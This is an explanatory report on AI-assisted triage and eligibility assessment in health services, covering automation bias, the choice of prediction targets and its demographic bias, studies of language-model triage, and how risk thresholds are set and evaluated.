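# AI-assisted triage and eligibility assessment in health services: design, automation bias and evaluation

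## Triage, eligibility assessment and automation bias: the basic terms

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and often by where they should get it. Eligibility assessment means deciding whether a person qualifies for a service, a funding level or insurance cover. Health services have long done both with questionnaires and scales that turn a person's circumstances into a category, and software now does part of the work. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), for example, patients can describe a complaint in an online form before they speak to anyone. According to RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, AI is already used at this first contact in some areas, but there is little evidence on how well it works and for whom.

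Designers usually count on staff to catch the software's mistakes, but staff sometimes miss them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other available evidence contradicts it.

### Two ordinary cases

A man of 58 walks into an emergency department with chest pain. A triage nurse has a few minutes to ask when the pain began, look at his skin and breathing, take his pulse and blood pressure, and give him an urgency level. The level determines his place in the queue and is not a diagnosis. The nurse can change it while he waits, for example by raising it if he turns grey before a doctor has seen him.

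A woman of 82 who lives alone has had a fall and asks for help with washing and shopping. An assessor visits and fills in a form about her mobility, her memory and the help her family gives. The answers determine whether she qualifies for home care and how much she gets; in Australia, an algorithm sets that level. A few minutes' delay would not harm her, but a wrong result can last for months. No staff are watching her as they would a patient in a waiting room, so she may have to notice the error herself and appeal.

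### Urgency scales and the cost of a wrong level

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out its current version, the fifth, as four questions that the nurse takes in order:

- Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
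- Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids, will a stable patient need? The answer separates levels 3, 4 and 5.
- Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

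The man with chest pain belongs in level 1 if his circulation is failing and he needs support at once. If he is stable but the pain suggests an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle), he belongs in level 2. An electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes can help to determine his level.

The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, has 52 flowcharts for different complaints, such as "Headache" and "Shortness of breath". The nurse picks the one that fits the patient's complaint and works down a ranked list of signs, called discriminators, until one applies. That sign determines the patient's urgency category. Each category has a maximum wait for a doctor, whereas the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sets no waiting times.

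| Level | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester category | Manchester maximum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate life-saving intervention | Immediate (red) | 0 minutes |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Very urgent (orange) | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Stable, needs two or more kinds of resource | Urgent (yellow) | 60 minutes |
| 4 | Stable, needs one kind of resource | Standard (green) | 120 minutes |
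| 5 | Stable, needs none | Non-urgent (blue) | 240 minutes |

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. An under-triaged patient may deteriorate while waiting. Over-triage harms other patients instead. *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* points out that it can delay the assessment of truly unwell patients, particularly when many less urgent ones are waiting.

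Under-triage can delay care, but a routine that does not depend on the triage level can protect patients from the delay. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients in 21 Californian emergency departments who had one of three dangerous diagnoses. Among those with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, under-triaged patients waited about 9 minutes longer for a scan order and about 18 minutes longer for an order for heart-rate-lowering drugs. They also spent about an hour longer in the department. For under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, which the researchers concede may not matter clinically, but the order for blood-pressure drugs came 33 minutes later. Under-triaged patients with a major heart attack had almost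 no delay. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for a rapid ECG in patients with possible heart attacks, and the ECG order came within five minutes whatever the triage level.

The same research group had earlier estimated, in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), that 3.3% of 5.3 million adult visits were under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. True urgency cannot be measured directly, so the researchers inferred it from what happened to each patient. For example, a patient in level 3 who went on to need a critical drug counted as under-triaged. This standard is demanding because it judges the nurse's decision using information that arrived later. It can also understate over-triage, because a high level may prompt tests that then appear to justify it. The researchers considered about two-thirds of the under-triage less important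 clinically, which leaves some 58,000 visits where it probably did matter.

### Three kinds of software

Fixed scoring rules are the oldest kind. Experts write down which answers lead to which category, and the same answers always give the same result. ESI and the Manchester system are both fixed rules, and the Manchester flowcharts do not learn from data even when they run on a computer. These rules still require human judgement. Someone has to decide whether a situation is "high-risk", and the Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses got that step of ESI right only about 43% of the time.

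In a machine-learned risk model, an algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. It fits them to past records so that the output comes as close as possible to a recorded quantity, such as admission to intensive care, called the target or label. The output is usually a probability, which still needs a threshold, the score at which a case moves into another category. Sax and colleagues point to an electronic triage system of this general type that separated mid-level patients better than ESI did and identified more of those who needed admission.

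Large language models are also products of machine learning, but they take in ordinary text. They can propose a category from a nurse's note or a referral letter, or converse with a patient as a chatbot. Slight changes of wording can alter their answers, which is not true of a flowchart with ticked boxes. Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* and found that older machine-learning methods scored urgency consistently, whereas generative models were faster but leaned towards over-triage. Both are called "AI", but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

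### Advice, default or binding output

What happens if the member of staff does nothing? The answer shows which position the software's output holds.

If the output is advice, it has no effect until someone acts on it. A risk score appears beside the record of the man with chest pain, and the nurse still has to choose a level. If the output is a default, the system fills in the level, which stands unless the nurse changes it. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* describes a default of this kind, in which the computerised flowchart assigns a category and a nurse who disagrees can overrule it. Replacing the system's result in this way is called an override.

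Staff have no such choice when an output is binding. Suppose the assessor enters the 82-year-old woman's answers, the program returns a low funding level, and the assessor can see that it is too low for someone who cannot safely get out of the bath. If the assessor has no power to change the level, the output is binding, however it is worded on the screen. It still binds the assessor even if another office can hear an appeal.

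The output of any software, from a ten-line scoring rule to a large language model, can be either binding or advisory. Much of the risk depends on which it is, because that determines whether anyone can stop an error before it reaches the patient.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 need urgent care. A model flags 135 of them as urgent, 40 correctly and 95 wrongly.

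Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who responds to these flags will therefore find that about seven in ten are false alarms, even though the sensitivity and specificity seem high. Positive predictive value falls as the condition gets rarer. With only 10 urgent patients in the 1,000, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 7%.

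Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns each of 100 patients a 20% risk of needing intensive care, about 20 of them should need it.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.85 means the true case scores higher in 85 of 100 such pairs, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so a model can rank patients well and still badly misstate their risk.

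All of these figures describe a tool in a particular place, so a single published sensitivity is a weak guide to what a hospital elsewhere should expect. For patients who turned out to need critical treatment, Sax and colleagues put the sensitivity of ESI at 65.9% and its specificity at 83.4%. In *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues (2017) studied one triage system in three hospitals and found that its sensitivity among adults ranged from 47% at a university hospital in Rotterdam to 87% at a community hospital in the Lisbon area. Both the patients and the measurement differed between hospitals. The Portuguese hospital had no data on emergency surgery or on admission to high care (a level of care below intensive care), both of which counted as signs of true urgency in Rotterdam. Some urgent patients may therefore have been left out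 of the Portuguese calculation.

### Why a wrong output stands

In the usual formal definition of automation bias, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring). This bias leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a woman arrives at the emergency department tired, nauseated and short of breath, but without the chest pain that most people associate with a heart attack. The software proposes level 3. The nurse notices that she is pale and sweating but accepts level 3 and sends her to the waiting room. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a department uses software that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening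 response to infection. A feverish man becomes confused, but no alert appears, so the nurse does not repeat his vital signs. *Deciding with the machine* gives an example from the wards, in which a novice delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

The line between the two can blur because staff may treat a low risk score, which is advice, much like the absence of an alert. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, groups low scores and missing alerts together as false reassurance.

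The nurse might have missed the sepsis without the software, so the mistake alone does not show automation bias. To show it, researchers need to compare people who use the software with people who do the same task unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made this comparison. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than participants without the software did. When the software was correct, it cut prescribing errors by more than half. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, reports more generally that decision support mostly improves performance but can introduce new errors that people often fail to recognise.

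Attributing an error to automation bias is a claim about how someone was thinking, which is influenced by their attention, workload and earlier experience of the system. A wrong output can also go uncorrected when the person who received it did not believe it.

Pressure is one such situation. The Emergency Nurses Association says it is "dangerous but not uncommon" for colleagues to press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded or short of staff. This can happen without software, but software can add to the pressure if managers count overrides or ask for a written reason for each one. The nurse in the first example might have known that level 3 was wrong but lacked the energy for another argument.

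In the other situation, the person lacks the power to decide, as when the home-care assessor disagrees with a binding result. Calling the outcome automation bias would blame the assessor's judgement for a choice that somebody else made when the system was designed.

In all of these cases, the records show only that the software produced a level and nobody changed it. A high rate of agreement between staff and software is therefore poor evidence that staff trust the software or that it is right. The causes also need different remedies. Training in how the model fails may help a nurse who trusts it too much. It does not help a nurse who fears a reprimand, who needs a manager willing to defend overrides, or an assessor whose screen has no field for a different answer. These causes can overlap. When an override takes three forms and a supervisor's signature, staff may have no practical way to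 use it on a busy night.

A case reaches that point only after several earlier decisions. Developers choose what the model predicts and which records it uses, and someone sets the thresholds that turn its scores into categories. The result then goes to a patient, nurse, assessor or insurer, who may follow it, question it or have no say. Tests are needed to find out whether the arrangement does any good, first on cases where the output cannot affect care and later in live use. The choice of target comes first because a model that predicts the wrong quantity can be accurate by every measure above and still give the wrong person low priority.

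## What the model is built to predict, and from what data

Developers start building an emergency triage model from the records of past visits. Each record has to supply the target, which is what the model should predict, and the inputs, which are the facts that staff knew when the patient arrived. Hospitals have plenty of this data, but they did not collect it to build triage models.

### From arrival to a probability

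Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) describes what a triage nurse records in a department that uses the Emergency Severity Index: demographic details, the chief complaint, and first vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The nurse may add a short free-text note, and the hospital may hold a history of earlier diagnoses.

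Developers have to cut each record off at the point where the model would make its prediction. The same file also holds blood results, scans and doctors' notes added later, and a model that uses them will do well on old visits but lack those inputs when a new patient arrives. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) finds this fault in an earlier test of language models, which relied on clinical notes that staff wrote afterwards.

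An algorithm then fits the model. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each input a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a patient, and converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). In an invented example, the target is admission to intensive care. Every patient starts at −4.0, and the model adds 0.3 for an age over 55, 0.9 for chest pain, 0.8 for a pulse above 100 and 1.2 for an oxygen saturation below 92%. A 58-year-old man with chest pain and a pulse of 110 has a total of −2.0, or a risk of about 12%. If his saturation is also low, the total is −0.8 and the risk about 31%. Neural networks and boosted decision trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) can capture more complicated patterns, but their output depends on the target in the same way.

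If nobody measures the man's oxygen saturation, the software has to fill in a value. Developers often use the median from the training data, which is a normal saturation. His predicted risk then stays at 12% even if his true saturation is 88%.

Gaps in a patient's history are hard to notice, because a person whose illness was never recorded looks the same in the data as a healthy one. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) examines this problem for diabetes, using an American health survey that includes both reported diagnoses and measured blood sugar. Many people with diabetes have never been diagnosed, so models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. Adding insurance status as an input made the predictions worse, probably because people without insurance see doctors less and so are diagnosed less often, which makes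 them look healthier than they are. A model that corrected for poor access to care predicted diabetes better.

### Nurses' levels or patients' outcomes

Developers of triage models often choose between predicting the urgency level that a nurse gave the patient and predicting what happened to the patient later, such as intensive care, emergency surgery, death or admission to a ward.

Triage levels assigned by nurses are easy to obtain because every visit has one. A model that fits them well will rate a patient as a typical nurse would. Differences between strict and lenient nurses partly cancel out over thousands of visits, but the model learns the mistakes that most nurses share. Sax and colleagues judged nearly a third of the nurse-assigned levels in their Californian data to be wrong. Developers who test the model against levels like these will count a shared mistake as correct when the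 model repeats it.

Outcomes depend less directly on the nurse's opinion, but they reflect everything staff did after triage, including successful treatment. Admission also depends on the number of free beds, the doctor's habits and whether the patient has help at home.

The three invented patients below would get different levels under the two targets. The last two columns assume thresholds that turn a higher predicted risk into a more urgent level.

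| Patient on arrival | Level that nurses usually gave | What usually happened | Model trained on nurses' levels | Model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 61, tired, nauseated and breathless, without chest pain | 3 | Heart attack, intensive care | 3 | 2 |
| Man of 30, severe allergic reaction, struggling to breathe | 1 | Adrenaline worked, home the same day | 1 | 4 |
| Man of 84, minor fall, nobody at home | 4 | Admission because he could not manage alone | 4 | 3 |

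Outcomes are the better target for the woman, whose symptoms nurses tend to underrate, but they are a dangerous target for the man with the allergic reaction. Cases like his look harmless in the records because staff treated them within minutes, and a model that sends him to the waiting room delays the treatment that produced those good outcomes. Developers can correct for this by counting urgent treatment as a sign of urgency, as Sax and colleagues did with critical drugs. The target then depends on who received treatment, so a patient whose emergency everyone missed may still count as a mild case.

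Diagnoses have the same weakness. A heart attack enters the record only if someone orders the tests that reveal it, so a patient who had one but went home untested may look in the data like a patient who didn't. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose true condition becomes known. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists laboratory testing and diagnosis among the fields where researchers have encountered it, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats it as one way models that predict acute coronary syndrome from ECGs can fail.

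The two targets, nurses' triage levels and later events, sometimes conflict. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compares them for 226 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. Of the 117 patients with an urgent course, who needed substantial treatment or a hospital bed, nurses had put 13 in the two lowest of five levels. Of the 96 patients with a mild course, nurses had put 18 in the three highest. The two targets therefore disagree on whether the patient was urgent in 31 of the 226 visits, or about one in seven. Nurses put none of the 13 patients with a life-threatening course in the two lowest levels, so the disagreements were all among less severe cases.

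### When the target was cost

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk models to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used model. They cite industry estimates that tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

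The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the model's input data and scores, and the patients' later costs and health records. The model scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

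They tested whether the score was calibrated between groups. If it measures need fairly, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. They were not equally ill: at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8).

The model ranked Black patients too low because its developers had trained it to predict health care costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more. But because access to care is unequal, the system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Even a model that predicted these costs perfectly could still have ranked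 Black patients too low.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the size of the disparity with a simulation, described in NIHCM's *Research Insights*. They replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised Black patients' share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%, without any retraining of the algorithm. In a separate test, the researchers retrained the algorithm on a combination of health and cost, which removed 84% of the bias, according to the trade publication HealthExec. They measured bias here as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

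After publication, the researchers kept collaborating on the algorithm without pay and offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from their own. Later work supports their diagnosis. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fitted two simple models that differed only in their target: one predicted cost and the other predicted the number of chronic conditions. The audit measured a gap of 0.47 conditions between the two models, in a cohort that averaged 1.35, and concluded that predicting health instead of cost substantially reduced the disparity. There is less evidence on other algorithms than this case's fame suggests. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a systematic review, found 58 eligible studies, of which 41 dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities and 14 only with an algorithm's effect on disparities.

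A health target has weaknesses too. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which may again favour people with good access to care. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. A model trained on either a cost or a health target doesn't test that assumption, because it predicts need rather than benefit.

### Demographic differences in past triage

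Observational studies have found that nurses in American emergency departments give Black and Hispanic patients less urgent triage levels than White patients with the same chief complaint. A model trained on those levels will tend to reproduce the difference. Removing race from the inputs may not help, because other details about a patient can correlate with race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports this kind of indirect discrimination in language models.

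It is less clear how much of the difference is error. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that structural racism affects access to health care, which confounds the comparison. For example, people without a family doctor may bring milder problems to the emergency department, in which case a lower urgency level would be correct. Developers who raised the urgency of such labels would introduce errors. Standardised cases are a better test because researchers can give nurses the same clinical facts and vary only the patient's race or ethnicity.

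Training a model to predict outcomes instead does not necessarily remove the problem. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found disparities in children's emergency care even between groups with the same triage level. They were widest among children with normal vital signs, public insurance, moderate deprivation or a home far from the hospital. A model the researchers trained to predict admission gave the triage level more weight for Black children than for White children, which they attribute to disparities in how staff had assigned the levels. A model that predicts admission could therefore still reflect nurses' bias if it uses the triage level as an input.

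A model's tendency to copy people can also be useful to researchers. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, trained a language model to imitate human triage decisions in order to measure gender disparities in those decisions. In a counterfactual test of this kind, researchers change only the patient's recorded sex and check whether the predicted triage level changes. The model therefore has to reproduce any bias in the human decisions.

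### What language models add

Triage forms have no field for much of what worries a nurse, but a free-text note may record that a patient is "grey and sweaty", or that his wife says he is not himself. Older models can use such remarks only after someone has turned them into codes or word counts, whereas a language model can use the note itself as input, or a transcript of the whole interview.

Language models also make errors that a scoring rule cannot. Wong and Wong warn that a model may hallucinate, producing plausible statements that are false or unsupported, and so base an urgency level on invented reasoning or outdated rules. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* found that particular words changed the severity that models assigned, whether the text framed them positively or negatively. A note that rules out alcohol misuse could therefore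 shift a patient's level much as a note that reports it would.

Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, tested what interviews contribute to triage prediction at Lille University Hospital. The inputs were transcripts of nurses' conversations with patients, plus age, sex, vital signs, pain score and complaint. The target was a level on FRENCH, the national six-level triage scale. Three senior emergency physicians set each patient's level by consensus from what was known at triage, without seeing the nurse's level or the outcome. They initially disagreed in 155 of 657 cases, so even a careful expert label depends a good deal on judgement.

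Lansiaux compared three machine-learning models. The one built on FlauBERT, a French language model, agreed exactly with the physicians in 90.0% of cases, against 30.3% for the triage nurses. Neither figure is reliable. The learning curves show that the FlauBERT model was right on every training case but only about half of the unseen validation cases. A model that gets all 526 training cases and half of the 131 validation cases right will score 90% over the full 657. The paper states that it reports validation results, but its sensitivity for the two most urgent levels is calculated from 90 patients, the number at those levels in the whole dataset. The ranking reverses on the validation cases alone, where the simplest model scores about 72%, the next about 60% and the FlauBERT model about 50%.

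The nurses' score is inconsistent with the paper's description of its methods. The score implies that nurses chose a level more than one step from the physicians' in about half of the cases, or some 330, but the number given in that description is 47.

The paper lists other limits. Fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings, which cover 0.9% of the department's 73,236 visits. The recordings probably left out chaotic shifts and patients who were confused or did not speak French well. Only four patients were at the most urgent triage level. The study did not check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. The paper recommends trials with more than 10,000 patients across several hospitals.

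To limit what the language model made up, the Hong Kong study used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Here it added sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 past visits. Wong and Wong ran the same model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without this material on 236 real triage notes, after removing everything that staff learned later. Experienced triage nurses, who could not see the original triage level, set the reference answers.

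With retrieval, exact agreement with those answers rose from 54.2% to 80.2%, and over-triage, counted across three broad urgency groups, fell from 68 patients to 30. When judged by patients' outcomes, the system with retrieval recognised 124 of 130 patients with an urgent or life-threatening course, while the nurses who had originally seen them recognised 117. The system and the nurses rated about as many mild cases correctly. Without retrieval, the model recognised only two fewer of the 130 patients than with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In single runs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 also agreed with the answers more often when they used retrieval, but all three models are older than those a hospital would choose today.

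Retrieval also depends on the quality of the labels. Nurses had assigned the levels in the 3,000 past cases, and Wong and Wong acknowledge that some may be wrong. They also list other limitations: the study was retrospective, took place in one hospital and did not measure automation bias or any effect on nurses' work. Only 13 patients had a life-threatening course, so the study provides little evidence about the rarest and most serious errors.

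The model under-triaged almost as many patients with retrieval as without it (three versus four), but the errors were different. Without retrieval, it put four urgent patients in the non-urgent group, where the typical wait was about 240 minutes. With retrieval, it instead put three patients who needed immediate care in the urgent group, where the typical wait was about 32 minutes. However, the number of patients it wrongly rated as immediate fell from 40 to 13 with retrieval.

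## How a risk score becomes an urgency category

In the invented model above, a 58-year-old man with chest pain and a fast pulse has a 12% risk of needing intensive care. The nurse cannot tell from that figure alone whether he should be seen before patients who arrived earlier. Someone has to choose the risk at which a patient moves into a more urgent category. The choice depends on how many needless escalations they would accept to avoid missing one critically ill patient, a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from data.

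### The threshold rule

Let C_FP be the loss from a needless escalation (a false positive) and C_FN the loss from a missed case (a false negative), both measured in the same unit, such as money or deaths. A patient has probability *p* of being critically ill.

- If staff leave the patient in the lower category, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN.
- If they escalate, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.

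Escalation costs less when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is smaller than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same derivation and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a miss is 50 times worse than a needless escalation, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the risk for the man with chest pain is well above that. The threshold rises to 20% if a miss is only four times worse, so he would wait unless the nurse also found a low oxygen saturation, which would raise his risk to 31%.

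The rule also works in reverse, so any threshold implies how harmful one error is relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were 20% or more. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50%, the natural choice for someone who only wants the most likely answer, treats the two errors as equally harmful.

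This simple version assumes that correct decisions cause no harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption in an example about ovarian tumours. It estimates that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found and 5% of those who have needless surgery. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the risk of death or severe illness by 80 percentage points, and needless surgery raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

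Researchers often use software to pick the threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data. In the ovarian example, that threshold was 31%. It would have missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 2% at the 6% threshold, but specificity rose from 61% to 85%. This method treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, which few patients would accept. The selected threshold also varies from one sample to the next. Wynants and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as 'the' sensitivity" of a risk model, because sensitivity depends on the threshold.

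People also disagree about how to weigh the harm of a false positive against the harm of a missed case. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes this ratio as subjective and likely to differ between clinicians and between patients. One practical way to choose a range of thresholds is to ask people how many false positives they would accept to find one true case. Someone who would accept 16 needless operations to find one cancer has a threshold of 1/17, again about 6%, while someone more worried about missing a cancer might choose 1%.

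The right threshold depends as much on the action it triggers as on the illness. A low threshold suits repeating a set of vital signs, which takes little effort, but would be reckless for limiting treatment. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in neurocritical care. At a second site, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived, and the researchers warn against using their threshold to withdraw life support.

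A five-level triage scale needs four thresholds, and each must balance the harm of rating patients too urgent against the harm of rating them not urgent enough. Categories also lose information. With a threshold of 2%, patients with risks of 1.9% and 2.1% are almost equally ill but join different queues. Wynants and colleagues prefer to use the risk estimate without categories where there is time to discuss it, but accept that emergency staff need categories to act quickly.

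### Ten thousand visits

Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are critically ill, and the model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% at the chosen threshold. The second column shows the same model in a department where critical illness is half as common.

| | 200 critically ill | 100 critically ill |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients found | 170 | 85 |
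| Critically ill patients missed | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 980 | 990 |
| All patients flagged | 1,150 | 1,075 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.8% | 7.9% |

Halving the prevalence halves the number of critically ill patients found but hardly changes the number of false alarms, because very few patients at either department are critically ill. Staff at the second department would respond to about 12 false alarms for each critically ill patient found, compared with about six at the first. Frequent false alarms can also affect how much staff trust the next alarm.

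Whether 980 false alarms are too many depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Decision curve analysis, a method for comparing models at different thresholds, accounts for this with net benefit. Net benefit is the number of true cases found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how bad it is relative to a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the first department's net benefit is 170 − 980/50, or about 150 patients. If a miss is only five times as bad, it is 170 − 980/5, or −26, and the department would do better to flag nobody. It could also raise the threshold to 1/6, or about 17%, which would remove many of the false alarms.

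A 2% threshold can be right even when the positive predictive value is 15%, because the two figures describe different patients. The 15% is an average over everyone flagged, including people who are obviously very ill. Among patients who only just reach the threshold, there are about 50 false alarms for each true case, which is the trade-off accepted when the harm of a missed case was weighed against that of a false alarm.

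### What a good AUC leaves open

AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a department has to use particular ones. For example, in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) used 135,470 adult visits from a national American survey to predict admission to intensive care or death in hospital, which occurred in 2.1% of visits. Two of their models, a random forest (many decision trees with their results combined) and boosted decision trees, had the same AUC of 0.85.

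Among 40,641 test visits with 823 critically ill patients, the random forest flagged 13,652 people and found 707 of the critically ill. The boosted trees flagged 9,580 and found 620. The random forest therefore found 87 more patients but raised 3,985 more false alarms, or about 46 for each additional patient found. At these settings, a department that considers a miss 50 times worse than a false alarm should narrowly prefer the random forest, and one that considers it 20 times worse should prefer the boosted trees. With either model, only 5% to 6% of the people flagged were critically ill (the positive predictive value).

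Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, report an AUC of 0.828 for a model tested at a Chinese hospital. At their threshold of 10.6%, the model flagged 42 of the 64 patients who became critically ill within 72 hours. By the threshold rule, using this threshold means treating a miss as about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The positive predictive value was 28.6%, but the study included only patients who went on to observation or hospital care, 11.6% of whom became critically ill. If the prevalence were 2% and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 6%. The researchers treat the results as exploratory because they had looked at these test patients in an earlier analysis.

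The largest recent summary has the same gap. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2026) is a systematic review of 27 studies of digital triage. Only four studies, all about critical illness in adults, were similar enough to combine. Their pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The researchers would expect an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922 in a new setting.

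In each of the four studies, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. The studies, including the one by Raita and colleagues, date from 2018 to 2021, so the pooled figure doesn't show how current large language models perform. Ashour and colleagues found that studies reported thresholds and calibration poorly. They assessed 14 prediction-model studies for risk of bias and rated one as low risk, seven as unclear and six as high.

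The review also includes a scenario model to estimate what the accuracy figures might mean in practice. It projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. Even the least favourable combination, 120 extra false escalations for 12 fewer misses, amounts to ten for each miss avoided, which seems worthwhile if a miss is 50 times worse than a false escalation.

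However, these figures are projections rather than results observed in a hospital. When a study did not report how common critical illness was, the researchers typically assumed 5% to 10%, well above the 2.1% in the American survey. The number of misses avoided is proportional to prevalence, so 38 at a prevalence of 10% would fall to about 8 at 2%.

The projected false escalations also look low compared with the results of Raita and colleagues, whose study is among the scenario model's sources. Their boosted trees found about 52 more critically ill patients per 10,000 visits than a rule that counted everyone in the two most urgent ESI levels as high-risk, but they also raised about 875 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra patient found. A department could still find this worthwhile, but it would need far more staff and space than the projection suggests.

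### The same threshold at another hospital

The threshold rule compares costs with a probability, so it works only if the probability is right. *To do or not to do* (2021) therefore makes calibration a condition of using the rule.

Suppose a hospital buys a model and sets the threshold at 2%, but at that hospital the model reports half of each patient's true risk. A patient then needs a true risk of 4% to reach the threshold. Staff believe they are treating a miss as about 50 times worse than a false alarm, but the effective ratio is 24. If the model instead reports double the true risk, the effective threshold is 1% and the ratio is about 99. The AUC would not reveal either error.

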